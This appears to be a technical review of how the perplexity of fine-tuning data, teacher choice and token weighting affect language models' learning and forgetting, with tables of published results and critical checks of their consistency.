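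A further experiment suggests that they are right. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-72B and trained Mistral-7B on the most probable one. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the responses, GRAPE raised the win rate to 33.1%, from 24.3% with a ready-made set of Qwen2.5-72B's answers. After a correction for length, the rate rose only from 25.8% to 28.1%. The trained model's responses had therefore probably become longer, whereas selecting by total probability would have favoured the shortest answers.

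Likely answers can also be too close to what the model would write anyway. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, had it generate solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those solutions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.4 with this method, compared with 36.8 when trained on the original dataset. They attribute the lower score to a lack of variety, though errors in the weaker model's solutions could also have contributed.

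### Fluent answers in the wrong style

Repetition can make an answer look more familiar than it is. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) compares GPT-4's direct answers with answers a teacher model wrote in a deliberately redundant style. On a set of commonsense questions, the redundant answers had a lower perplexity under Mistral-7B (4.94, compared with 5.55 for the direct answers), although Mistral itself would rarely write so redundantly.

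One proposal is to measure an answer's familiarity by its average similarity to the answers the model itself would write. If only identical answers count as similar, this average equals the probability that the model writes that exact answer. Perplexity is computed from that probability, so it ignores answers that make the same points in other words.

Self-aligned perplexity avoids computing that average, which would be impractical. The target model first answers a small sample of questions. To score a teacher's answer to the first question, the method puts the model's own answer to the second question in the prompt, with an instruction to follow its style, and computes the perplexity of the teacher's answer. Using a different question keeps the model from copying the content of its own answer.

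Mistral scored 62.7% on GSM8K after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers. Ordinary perplexity was lower for the direct answers (1.96 compared with 2.09), but self-aligned perplexity was lower for the step-by-step answers (2.26 compared with 2.45), which had produced the higher score.

Choosing the teacher and prompt by self-aligned perplexity on 50 examples gave a small overall gain. Across three models and a range of tasks, it gave an average accuracy of 64.19%, compared with 62.97% averaged over all the available choices and about 63.5% for always using Claude's direct answers. The choice mattered much more on some tasks than on others. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a test of calling software tools ranged from 33.9% to 45.7% depending on the teacher and prompt, while on GSM8K the range was under two points.

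Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on code, mathematics and general data for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. Perplexity consistently predicted how effective the training was, often better than the similarity between the training data and the benchmark did. But the datasets differ in both their questions and their answers, so the correlation doesn't show which of these matters.

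Perplexity is less useful for deciding which model to fine-tune. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compared variants of a one-billion-parameter model and found that perplexity was not enough to predict which would do best after fine-tuning. Other indicators reduced prediction errors by more than half.

### When the likeliest answer teaches little

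Training on an answer that the model already predicts well changes the model only slightly, so it may learn least from the most likely answer. Yang and colleagues tested this with long reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They had eleven teacher models each solve 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models separately on each teacher's solutions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B with six of the teachers, ordered by Qwen2.5-7B's mean loss on the solutions before training.

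| Teacher | Mean loss | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 |

Moderately likely solutions gave the best results. The teachers' own ability was also a poor predictor of how well the student learned from them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1 on the same tests and Qwen3-8B scored 82.5, but Qwen3-8B was the better teacher for this student.

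Yang and colleagues propose that good training text contains tokens that are improbable but still rank high among the student's options. Their Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR) is

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ loss

with both sums over the tokens of the response. A token's rank is one plus the number of tokens to which the student gave a higher probability. Lower ratios are better.

If every token in the five-token example was the student's first choice except the fourth, which was its second, the ranks add up to 6, and dividing by the total loss of 5.04 gives a ratio of 1.19. If 30 other tokens were more probable than the fourth, the ranks add up to 35 and the ratio is 6.95. The perplexity is 2.74 in both cases. A text of five first choices, each with a probability of 0.9, has a ratio of 9.5 because its total loss is so small. RSR therefore penalizes both far-fetched and very predictable text.

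Using the ratio of sums keeps tokens with very low loss from dominating the result, as they would if the ratios of individual tokens were averaged. For example, a first-choice token with a loss of 0.0001 has a ratio of 10,000. The cap of 100 likewise keeps a few very low-ranked tokens from having too much influence.

For each student, Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 teachers by RSR and by the student's final score, then compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for mean loss and 0.59 for mean rank (ignoring the sign). The correlation depended heavily on the cap, falling to 0.82 with a cap of 500 and to 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. Because there were only 11 teachers per student, the correlation may be lower in other settings.

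RSR also worked for choosing individual solutions. Each problem had 33 candidates, three from each of the 11 teachers. The final score, averaged over the five students, was 44.0 with random solutions, 45.1 with the most likely ones, 48.5 with those a language model rated best, and 51.3 with RSR. Using the best single teacher for each student gave 50.7, but finding that teacher requires training the student on each teacher's solutions.

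One weakness of RSR is that errors, like useful corrections, can be both improbable and highly ranked. If a teacher writes a wrong digit that the student model ranks second, RSR scores it like a useful correction. RSR can be computed without checking the answers, but it isn't a substitute for checking them.

### Scoring steps instead of whole responses

*The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) attributes the problem to the length of the text being scored. Choosing the response with the highest overall likelihood worked for short answers from a single teacher model but failed for long reasoning from several. In the paper's tests, this method even favored the worst teacher.

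An alternative, first called local naturalness, splits a response into reasoning steps. The student model scores each step using only a short window of preceding text, and the method averages the scores. The rationale is that a solution to a new problem rarely resembles any whole training solution, but its individual steps resemble many training steps. A short window may also reduce the advantage that long responses gain from having more preceding text to predict from.

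The method still selects for likely text, so the objection that a model learns little from such text still applies. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method's correlation with student performance was 0.51, only slightly higher than the 0.49 for ordinary mean loss.

*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) scores only the early tokens of each response. It reports that the best teacher is the one whose responses have the lowest average loss on these tokens under the pretrained student. This saves a lot of computation because the candidate teachers don't have to generate thousands of full solutions.

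Perplexity can also guide the teacher while it writes. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the teacher produces several candidate continuations at a time. The student computes the perplexity of each, and the method drops unsuitable ones before the teacher extends them. The student first trains on a few of the teacher's solutions, because otherwise its scores would partly reflect its unfamiliarity with their format.

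### Confident mistakes

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, ask how fast the student's loss on a solution would fall during training. With very small steps of gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Dividing by the loss gives the proportional rate, which they call learnability. To avoid computing gradients for every candidate, LARK estimates their lengths from the error vectors. For solutions to the same problem, the score in its algorithm is proportional to

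2 × (mean squared length of the error vectors) − c × (mean loss)

where c is the total of the first mean over all candidates divided by the total of the second. (One formula in the paper divides a sum over tokens by a mean, which would favour long solutions, but the algorithm divides a sum by a sum.)

The score therefore favours large corrections but penalizes high loss. Error vectors have a maximum length, but losses have no upper limit, so the score falls for extremely improbable tokens. It is higher for confident mistakes, which have the longest error vectors for a given loss. The estimate assumes that the gradient's length increases with that of the error vectors, which isn't always true.

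Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, favour the opposite kind of mistake. Their SeqLSS score discounts each token's loss according to U, the total probability that the student gave to all more probable tokens:

SeqLSS = Σ loss × (1 − U)⁴ / Σ loss

The table shows how differently the three methods treat the example's fourth token, which always has a probability of 0.02. The other four tokens are again the student's first choices. Higher scores are better.

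| Student's prediction at the fourth token | RSR of the sequence | SeqLSS of the sequence | Squared error vector of the fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong token has the other 0.98 | 1.19 | 0.22 | 1.92 |
| 30 wrong tokens share the other 0.98 | 6.95 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 50 tokens, including the right one, have 0.02 each | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

All three sequences have the same perplexity. LARK ranks the first highest because its error vector is the longest. SeqLSS gives almost no credit for a token when the student assigned nearly all the probability to another. RSR ranks the first and third about equally, and both clearly ahead of the second.

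Lan and colleagues intend SeqLSS to favor text that is both informative and learnable, but dividing by the total loss removes the reward for being informative. A solution made up entirely of the student's first choices always scores 1, the maximum, no matter how predictable it is.

Yu and colleagues compared LARK with the earlier methods on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with 33 solutions from 11 teachers. The table gives average scores on four tests of mathematics and science after training on one solution per problem. A question counts as solved if any of five attempts is correct.

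| Solutions chosen by | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.4 | 32.8 | 21.0 |
| GRAPE | 46.4 | 31.6 | 13.2 |
| Local naturalness | 49.5 | 33.5 | 22.8 |
| RSR | 50.9 | 32.4 | 22.5 |
| LARK | 58.0 | 41.1 | 26.3 |

For all three students, choosing the most likely solution was worse than choosing at random. This fits Just and colleagues' finding that whole-response likelihood fails on long reasoning from several teachers. GRAPE's successes came mostly from ordinary answers. LARK selected solutions that were much less likely than average. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mean probability of the correct token was 0.282 in the selected solutions, compared with 0.449 in all candidates.

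RSR did much worse here than in its original test, beating random choice by 2.4 points instead of 7.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The teachers that suited this student also differed between the two studies. In Yu and colleagues' study, students of GPT-OSS and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored above 65% on a set of competition problems, while students of Magistral-Small and Nemotron-Super scored below 55%. In Yang and colleagues' study, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and the two GPT-OSS models were the three worst of the 11 teachers for Qwen2.5-7B. Differences in the tests or the training setup could explain this, but a score that correctly predicts the best teachers in one study would get them wrong in the other.

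MI-Distillation changes the pool of answers as well as how they are selected. Lan and colleagues found that small student models often learn less from long reasoning than from short solutions. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 32.3 after training on QwQ-32B's long reasoning and 37.8 after training on short solutions from a model in the student's own family, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They therefore averaged the two teachers' weights in different proportions, which produced teachers that reason at intermediate lengths. For each problem, they kept the correct solution with the highest SeqLSS.

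This raised the average score to 40.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and 32.9 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.1 and 1.4 points above the best competing method. In a separate comparison using the same pool of solutions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 47.1 on five tests with SeqLSS, 44.9 with perplexity and 44.0 with random selection. Almost two-thirds of the lead over perplexity came from one of the five tests, so the size of the advantage may depend heavily on which tests are used.

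### Choosing which examples to keep

When each prompt has only one response, selection can only remove whole examples. Methods differ in which ones they remove. Selection by the instruction-following difficulty score keeps examples in which the question barely helps the model predict the answer, and these are usually harder. PPL-Factory, Zhang and Gross's method, selects different kinds of examples depending on how much data is to be kept.

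For mathematics problems, PPL-Factory scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, rescales both sets of scores to have the same mean and spread across the dataset, and adds them with weights of 1 for the reasoning and 0.5 for the answer. When keeping a large share of the data, it takes the lowest-scoring problems, which removes very difficult or faulty ones. It preserves variety in a small share by drawing at random from the middle of the ranking. To keep 700 problems, for example, it would draw half of a middle band of 1,400.

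Zhang and Gross support this rule with a derivation in which the best mix of easy and hard examples depends on the selection ratio. But the derivation assumes that an example's usefulness depends on that ratio, so the evidence for the rule comes from the experiments. The table gives accuracy for three instruction-tuned Llama models trained on the full datasets or on 10% of them.

| Model and test | All data | Random 10% | PPL-Factory 10% |
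|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 39.9% | 35.9% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 71.4% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 19.4% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 27.2% | 28.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 36.2% | 35.2% | 35.6% |

The paper's main result, that training on the selected 10% of the data beats training on the full set by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on MATH, holds only for the 3B model. A random 10% also beat the full set there, by 0.7 and 1.6 points, so much of the gain on GSM8K comes from training on less data. This may be because these models have already been fine-tuned extensively, and a smaller dataset disturbs that tuning less. The gain of 3.2 points over random selection on MATH is better evidence for the method.

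Scoring the two parts separately helped most when more of the data was kept. Trained on 30% of GSM8K, the 1B model reached 39.4% with the combined score, 36.5% with the loss on the whole response and 36.6% with random selection. With 10%, the three methods scored within about a point of each other.

The paper also compares PPL-Factory with methods that use more computing resources, testing the 8B model on GSM8K. With 1% of the data, PPL-Factory narrowly scored highest, at 62.9%, compared with 58.1% for random selection. With 10%, EL2N scored higher than PPL-Factory (71.7% compared with 70.2%), although it uses more memory. The paper's first comparison reports only 67.3% for PPL-Factory in the same setting. That unexplained difference of three points is larger than most of the gains over random selection.

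A simpler rule is to remove both extremes. In *SynthCoder*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models to fill in missing pieces of code, discarding the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. They reason that a model has already learned the easiest examples, while the hardest contain more errors. Because perplexity depends on the model, they scored and trimmed the data separately for each. The resulting models did well on code completion, but the researchers attribute the ablation results to better choices of which code to hide and to training against repetition, not to the trimming.

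Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, studied methods that choose examples by their resemblance to a target task rather than by perplexity. They trained Llama-2-7B on 500 to 10,000 selected examples and found that random subsets often matched or beat popular methods, especially as the number of examples grew. Even with few examples, when selection helped most, the subset that gave the lowest loss on sample questions from the target task did not always give the best performance on that task.

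## Surprising tokens and forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others. One hypothesis is that most of this damage comes from a minority of training tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Such tokens have long error vectors, and the square-root bound allows more forgetting when the loss is high, but neither fact shows that these tokens cause the forgetting seen in practice. If they do, a developer could protect the model's other abilities by leaving them out or giving them less weight. The model would learn less from them, which matters if they contain what the developer wants to teach.

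### Human answers and the model's own

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with 374 training examples, or on MATH. They measured forgetting as the average percentage change in score on four other tasks: GSM8K, science questions, database queries, and whichever of MBPP and MATH they had not trained on. A fall from 50% to 40% counts as −20%. The main runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

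Each problem had a human answer and the model's rewording of it. The model also wrote 32 answers of its own, and only the correct ones were kept. The table gives the results for Llama on MBPP. The last row is for a method called Selective Token Masking.

| Training answers | Mean perplexity | Change on other tasks | Change on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.83 | −34.7% | −2.2% |
| Human, reworded by the model | 1.69 | −5.3% | −9.6% |
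| The model's own | 1.16 | +3.1% | +1.6% |
| Human, with surprising tokens masked | – | −0.2% | +3.2% |

Correctness does not explain why training on the model's own answers did so little harm. Llama scored 72.6% on GSM8K before training on programs it had written, and between 77.0% and 77.8% afterward, whether all, three-quarters or none of the programs were correct.

Perplexity fits the MBPP results well but the MATH results less well. Llama's rewordings of the MATH solutions had a mean perplexity of 2.11, only slightly lower than the human solutions' 2.45, yet training on the rewordings lowered performance on other tasks by 1.1%, compared with 14.1% for the human solutions. A few rewordings with very high perplexity may have inflated their mean, since the variance was more than ten times that of the human solutions.

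Some of the measured forgetting probably reflects a change in answer format. More than half of Llama's performance drop after training on human MBPP answers came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 72.6% to 18.5%. The scoring program looks for the final number after a particular marker, so a model that stops writing the marker gets no credit even when its arithmetic is correct. Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 31.7% to exactly zero after ordinary training on MATH, which is hard to explain any other way.

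### Selective Token Masking

Selective Token Masking (STM) applies the hypothesis by excluding surprising tokens from the loss. Before training, the target model scores every token of the human answers once. STM then masks tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), but they remain as context for later tokens. In the main experiments this removed about 22–24% of the tokens from the loss. Scoring MBPP for Llama took 4.5 minutes of GPU time, compared with 16.8 hours to generate and check the model's own answers.

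In the five-token example, STM masks only the fourth token, which accounts for 78% of the loss. In the comparison sequence, which has the same perplexity, STM would mask all five tokens because each has a probability of 0.365, slightly below the limit.

Rho-1 often does the reverse, because it keeps tokens with a high excess loss. Wu and colleagues tried a related rule on MATH, keeping only tokens that became easier to predict after a first round of training on the same data. With this rule, Gemma scored 22.5% on MATH, compared with 30.3% with STM and 28.1% before any training. Unlike Rho-1, the rule didn't use better data to identify useful tokens.

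The model being fine-tuned also seems to be the best one to score the data. When the larger Gemma 2 9B was used to select which tokens to mask for the 2B model, performance on other tasks fell by 3.8%, compared with a rise of 0.4% when the 2B model was used instead. The smaller model may assign a low probability to tokens that the larger one predicts easily.

### How much of the effect comes from perplexity

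Masking any tokens at all could reduce forgetting, so Wu and colleagues also masked a quarter of the tokens at random and, separately, the quarter with the lowest perplexity. The table gives the results for Gemma on MBPP.

| Tokens masked | Change on other tasks | Change on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −25.2% |
| Random quarter | −8.6% | −15.6% |
| Least surprising quarter | −7.9% | −18.7% |
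| Most surprising quarter | +0.4% | 0.0% |
| Only those with perplexity above 1,000 (6%) | −2.9% | −11.4% |

Random masking removed more than three-quarters of the forgetting, so STM's choice of tokens accounts for at most the remaining nine points or so. Masking the least surprising quarter of tokens worked just as well, which is odd because those tokens have error vectors close to zero, and leaving them out should barely change training. Something other than the masked tokens must account for most of the drop from 38.2% to 7.9%, perhaps variation between runs or an unreported difference in the set-up. The paper gives three different figures for the unmasked model's change on MBPP itself (−15.5%, −21.8% and −25.2%), which also suggests the baseline is unstable.

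The last row is better evidence for the hypothesis, because masking only the 6% of tokens with a probability below one in a thousand reduced forgetting more than masking a random 25%.

For Llama, two tables report incompatible results for the random-masking control. Performance on other tasks changes by −6.6% in one and −40.4% in the other, although the change on the target task is the same in both. The −40.4% figure would strongly support the hypothesis, because it would mean random masking is no better than ordinary training. The −6.6% figure would suggest that random masking provides most of the benefit, as with Gemma.

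The unmasked runs are also a poor baseline because they made both models worse at the task they were trained on. A developer would normally change the settings before accepting such a result, as Wu and colleagues did for Llama on MBPP. Lowering the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ reduced the performance loss on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6% and changed the MBPP result from −2.2% to +1.3%. STM at the lower rate was slightly better on both (+1.4% and +2.2%). Wu and colleagues do not report how much the unmasked model forgot at the learning rates in between.

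Another remedy is a KL penalty, which raises the loss when the model's predictions move away from those of the original model. With this penalty, Llama's scores changed by −0.2% on other tasks and +2.2% on MBPP, close to the results of STM. The MBPP test has 378 problems, so +2.2% means five more correct answers than before training, and STM's result means seven more. Neither method taught the model much about MBPP, so little forgetting is to be expected.

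Ordinary training on MBPP did not cause severe forgetting in every model. Gemma 2 9B improved by 4.7% on the other tasks, and Mistral 7B improved by about 5%, as calculated from its accuracies. OLMo 2 7B lost 9.1%, and STM reduced that loss to 0.5%.

### The size of the weight change

Wu and colleagues suggest that low-perplexity data protects other abilities because it changes the weights less. They measured the total change by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared change in each weight.

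| Training answers for MBPP | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17.75 | 5.69 |
| Human, reworded by the model | 7.31 | 5.78 |
| The model's own | 6.53 | 4.03 |
| Human, with surprising tokens masked | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The Llama figures roughly fit this explanation. In Gemma, however, the reworded answers changed the weights as much as the human answers did, yet performance on other tasks fell by only 3.2% with the reworded answers, compared with 38.2% with the human ones. Llama's own answers changed its weights about twelve times as much as STM did, but caused no forgetting.

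Small weight changes can also harm performance on other tasks. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama on unmasked human answers with strong dropout and weight decay, two standard methods against overfitting, the weights changed by only 0.54, but the model lost 11.2% on other tasks. STM changed the weights by 0.55 and gained 1.9% in the same comparison. So the direction of the change matters as well as its size, and masking surprising tokens may improve the direction.

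### Instruction following and safety

The paper's appendix also reports scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a required length or format. After training on MBPP, Llama's score fell from 73.7% to 68.8% with ordinary training and was 73.8% with STM. Gemma's score rose from 57.6% to 60.2% with ordinary training and to 61.9% with STM. The settings that lowered Gemma's performance on the other four tasks by 38% therefore did not harm its ability to follow instructions.

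The safety test used about 500 harmful requests. Gemma refused 98.5% of them before training, 98.8% after ordinary training and 98.7% after STM. Wu and colleagues conclude that even training that causes severe forgetting on other tasks leaves safety intact. But their safety table lists the ordinarily trained models' changes on other tasks as −1.7% for Gemma and −1.6% for Llama, compared with the −38.2% and −34.7% reported elsewhere. The Llama figure matches the run with the lowest learning rate. The test therefore seems to have used models that had forgotten very little, so it does not show how severe forgetting affects refusals.

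### Giving surprising tokens less weight

Prashant and colleagues describe three softer methods, which keep every token but reduce the influence of unlikely ones. DFT multiplies each token's gradient by p, the probability the model gives that token. TALR multiplies the token's loss by p raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a constant. FLOW works on whole sequences and gives more weight to those with low loss.

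With DFT, the size of a token's correction is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at a probability of 0.5 and close to zero at both extremes. In the five-token example, DFT reduces the fourth token's share of the summed corrections from 52% to 3%, and TALR with τ = 2 reduces it to 16%. Under both methods, a token gains weight if it becomes more likely during training, so the model can eventually learn it, which a fixed mask would prevent. But these methods do little to raise the probability of a token that starts at one in a thousand.

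Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that probability is the wrong criterion. A token can be unlikely because the model is unsure what comes next, which is an opportunity to learn, or because the model confidently predicts a different token. They call the second case a confident conflict and consider it the main cause of forgetting. In a pilot experiment, they masked only the tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and forgetting nearly disappeared.

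Their method, EAFT, multiplies each token's loss by

weight = entropy of the 20 most likely tokens / ln 20

EAFT gives the fourth token of the five-token example a weight of 0.03 if the model puts the remaining 0.98 of its probability on one wrong token, and a weight of 1 if the model spreads its probability evenly over fifty tokens. These figures assume that EAFT rescales the top 20 probabilities to add up to 1. In both cases, STM masks the token and DFT gives it a weight of 0.02. EAFT also gives little weight to confident predictions that are right, but this matters less because they need almost no correction.

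Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by a much larger model. Each cell in the table gives the average score on three mathematics tests, then the average on three general tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 / 81.1 | 43.8 / 84.8 | 34.5 / 76.6 |
| Ordinary | 69.4 / 76.5 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 |
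| KL penalty | 69.0 / 79.6 | 53.6 / 80.9 | 36.7 / 70.5 |
| FLOW | 69.2 / 79.1 | 65.4 / 82.4 | 40.4 / 71.4 |
| DFT | 63.5 / 78.1 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 36.4 / 68.2 |
| TALR | 64.4 / 76.2 | 59.5 / 79.9 | 40.0 / 71.5 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / 80.1 | 65.5 / 83.7 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

EAFT preserved general ability best on all three models and scored at most a point lower in mathematics than ordinary training. DFT and TALR, which give less weight to every unlikely token, each did worse than ordinary training on the general tests for two of the three models. These results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that unlikely tokens in general cause the damage. The narrower hypothesis that confident conflicts cause it fits better, although EAFT beat FLOW by only 1.0 to 1.3 points. For Qwen3-4B, most of the forgetting came from a single test of Chinese pronouns, on which ordinary training lowered accuracy from 85.2%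 to 74.5%.

It is less clear why confident conflicts should be so harmful. Diao and colleagues say that these conflicts produce very large gradients. But when the correct token has the same low probability, the error vector of a confident mistake is at most about 40% longer than that of an uncertain prediction. If these tokens do far more damage, it is more likely because learning the correct token means suppressing a prediction that may be right in other contexts.

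When Diao and colleagues completely masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, where the model was most confident, Qwen3-4B's mathematics average fell to 65.6, below its score before training. EAFT raised the model's score on using software tools from 60.5 to only 60.8, while ordinary training raised it to 61.4. However, the model's score on the general tests fell by 3.6 points with EAFT, compared with 6.3 with ordinary training. Diao and colleagues warn that EAFT is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts, because it treats the corrections as conflicts and suppresses them. It also preserves the model's confident errors.

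### When the surprising tokens are the lesson

Prashant and colleagues object that masking or discounting surprising tokens stops a model from learning new facts. If a model is learning that an invented author was born in a particular city, for example, the city's name is new information and probably a surprising token. They tested the objection on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After training, the model had to choose between the correct answer and altered versions of it when the question was reworded. They measured forgetting as the average change in score, in percentage points, on four tests of common sense, general knowledge and instruction following.

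| Training | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, other tests | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0.0 | 52.8% | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Lower learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| STM | 53.8% | +0.6 | 50.8% | −3.4 |
| DFT | 55.8% | −1.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 | 63.3% | −4.8 |
| FLOW | 77.5% | −8.0 | 76.0% | −12.2 |
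| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

With STM, the models learned essentially none of the new facts. The mask depends on the model's predictions before training, so it permanently hides the tokens the model needs to learn. Raising the threshold improved accuracy but caused about as much forgetting as ordinary training. Llama with STM lost 3.4 points to forgetting despite learning essentially nothing, so removing surprising tokens does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities.

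A lower learning rate also worked much less well here than on MBPP, where the model had little to learn and tiny steps were enough. On the invented authors, the lower rate protected the model's other abilities, but Qwen3-4B learned less than half of what it could have.

FINCH, Prashant and colleagues' own schedule, keeps every token at full weight and changes only the learning rate:

learning rate = base rate / √(recent mean loss + ε), up to a maximum of 5 × 10⁻⁵

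Here ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. At a recent loss of 4 the rate is half the base rate, and at 0.25 it is twice the base rate, unless that exceeds the maximum. This scaling is meant to keep the main term of the square-root bound constant throughout training.

The recent loss is a moving average in which each new batch counts for 10%, so a single surprising batch barely changes FINCH's learning rate. If the average is 1 and the next batch has a loss of 4, the average rises to 1.3 and the learning rate falls by 12%. In practice, FINCH mostly starts with a low learning rate and raises it as the model learns the data. Unlike gradient clipping, it changes the step size directly.

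Prashant and colleagues also tested chemistry questions and instructions in Galician, a language with little pretraining text. Over all three tasks and both models, the changes on the other tests added up to −61.9 points with ordinary training and −3.9 with FINCH. How much masking lowered performance on the trained task depended on the task and the model. In chemistry, Llama scored 55.0% with STM and 55.8% with ordinary training, while Qwen3-4B scored 49.2% with STM and 62.5% with ordinary training. After STM, Llama's Galician answers were at least as good as the original model's in 95% of comparisons, compared with 97% after ordinary training.

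Surprising tokens may still contribute to forgetting, but these results show that a model can learn from them without forgetting much. It is less certain how much of the advantage comes from FINCH's formula. The fixed lower learning rate in the comparison was the highest that kept forgetting below two points, and Prashant and colleagues do not report the full trade-off at intermediate rates. A plain schedule with an equally slow start might achieve much of the same benefit.

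FINCH did not prevent all forgetting. Qwen3-4B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 13.9 points after ordinary training on the invented authors and by 2.6 with FINCH. The match between its stated confidence and its accuracy worsened by 14.7 points with ordinary training, 9.1 with FINCH and only 1.9 with STM. Some of the measured forgetting was again a change of style. After ordinary training, the model's average answer on IFEval shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, which makes it harder to satisfy instructions about length and content.

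### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Models often forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. Perplexity could explain this, since reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which usually have low perplexity.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, separated the effect of the training data from that of the training method. They trained a model on a new task with reinforcement learning, had it write answers, and used ordinary fine-tuning to train the original model on the correct ones. They also fine-tuned on two other sets, one of bare answers and one of reasoning by GPT-4o. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on a new set of mathematics problems.

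| Training | New problems | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 90.1% | 80.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.3% | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning on bare answers | 30.3% | 21.8% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning | 45.0% | 85.8% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the reinforcement-trained model's reasoning | 53.4% | 90.3% | 80.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of text thus preserved the model's abilities as well as reinforcement learning did. That text had a lower perplexity under the original model than GPT-4o's reasoning did. The ranking was similar for jigsaw puzzles, on which the original image-reading models scored zero. The larger model's accuracy at locating objects in pictures fell from 90.0% to 81.4% after training on the reinforcement-trained model's reasoning, to 52.5% after training on GPT-4o's reasoning, and to 32.9% after training on bare answers.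 Many failures after training on bare answers were again failures of format, in which the model replied with a list of numbers instead of the expected labelled coordinates.

The model's reasoning was useful as training data even though reinforcement learning had not taught it to solve the puzzles reliably. After one pass through them, it still solved fewer than 5%. Zhang and colleagues paired that model's reasoning with the correct answers and fine-tuned the original model on the result. The original model learned the task with about as little forgetting.

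They explain the benefit by a symmetry. A small training step on one text changes another text's log-probability by the learning rate times the dot product of the two texts' gradients. The dot product is the same in either order, so if learning old material made a text more likely, training on that text should make the old material more likely too. This holds only for small steps from the same weights, and pretraining started from very different weights. The text may also have low perplexity for reasons other than training on the old material.

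Perplexity is only part of their explanation. To account for the severe forgetting after training on bare answers, they estimated the interference between the new and old examples, which corresponds to K in Ren and Sutherland's formula. It was much larger for bare answers than for either kind of reasoning. In the smaller image model, GPT-4o's reasoning generally had lower estimated interference than the reinforcement-trained model's, but it caused more forgetting. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its higher perplexity.

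In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a related explanation based on the result of training instead of the data. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the trained model's predictions on the new task had moved from the original model's. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58% in the image experiment, which is another reason not to rely on the norms that Wu and colleagues report.

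In the image experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. For an image of a 4, 2 was as good an answer as 4. Shenfeld and colleagues could therefore calculate which correct labels would change the network's original predictions least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. GRAPE follows similar logic in choosing the most likely answer, although it can choose only from the answers in its pool.

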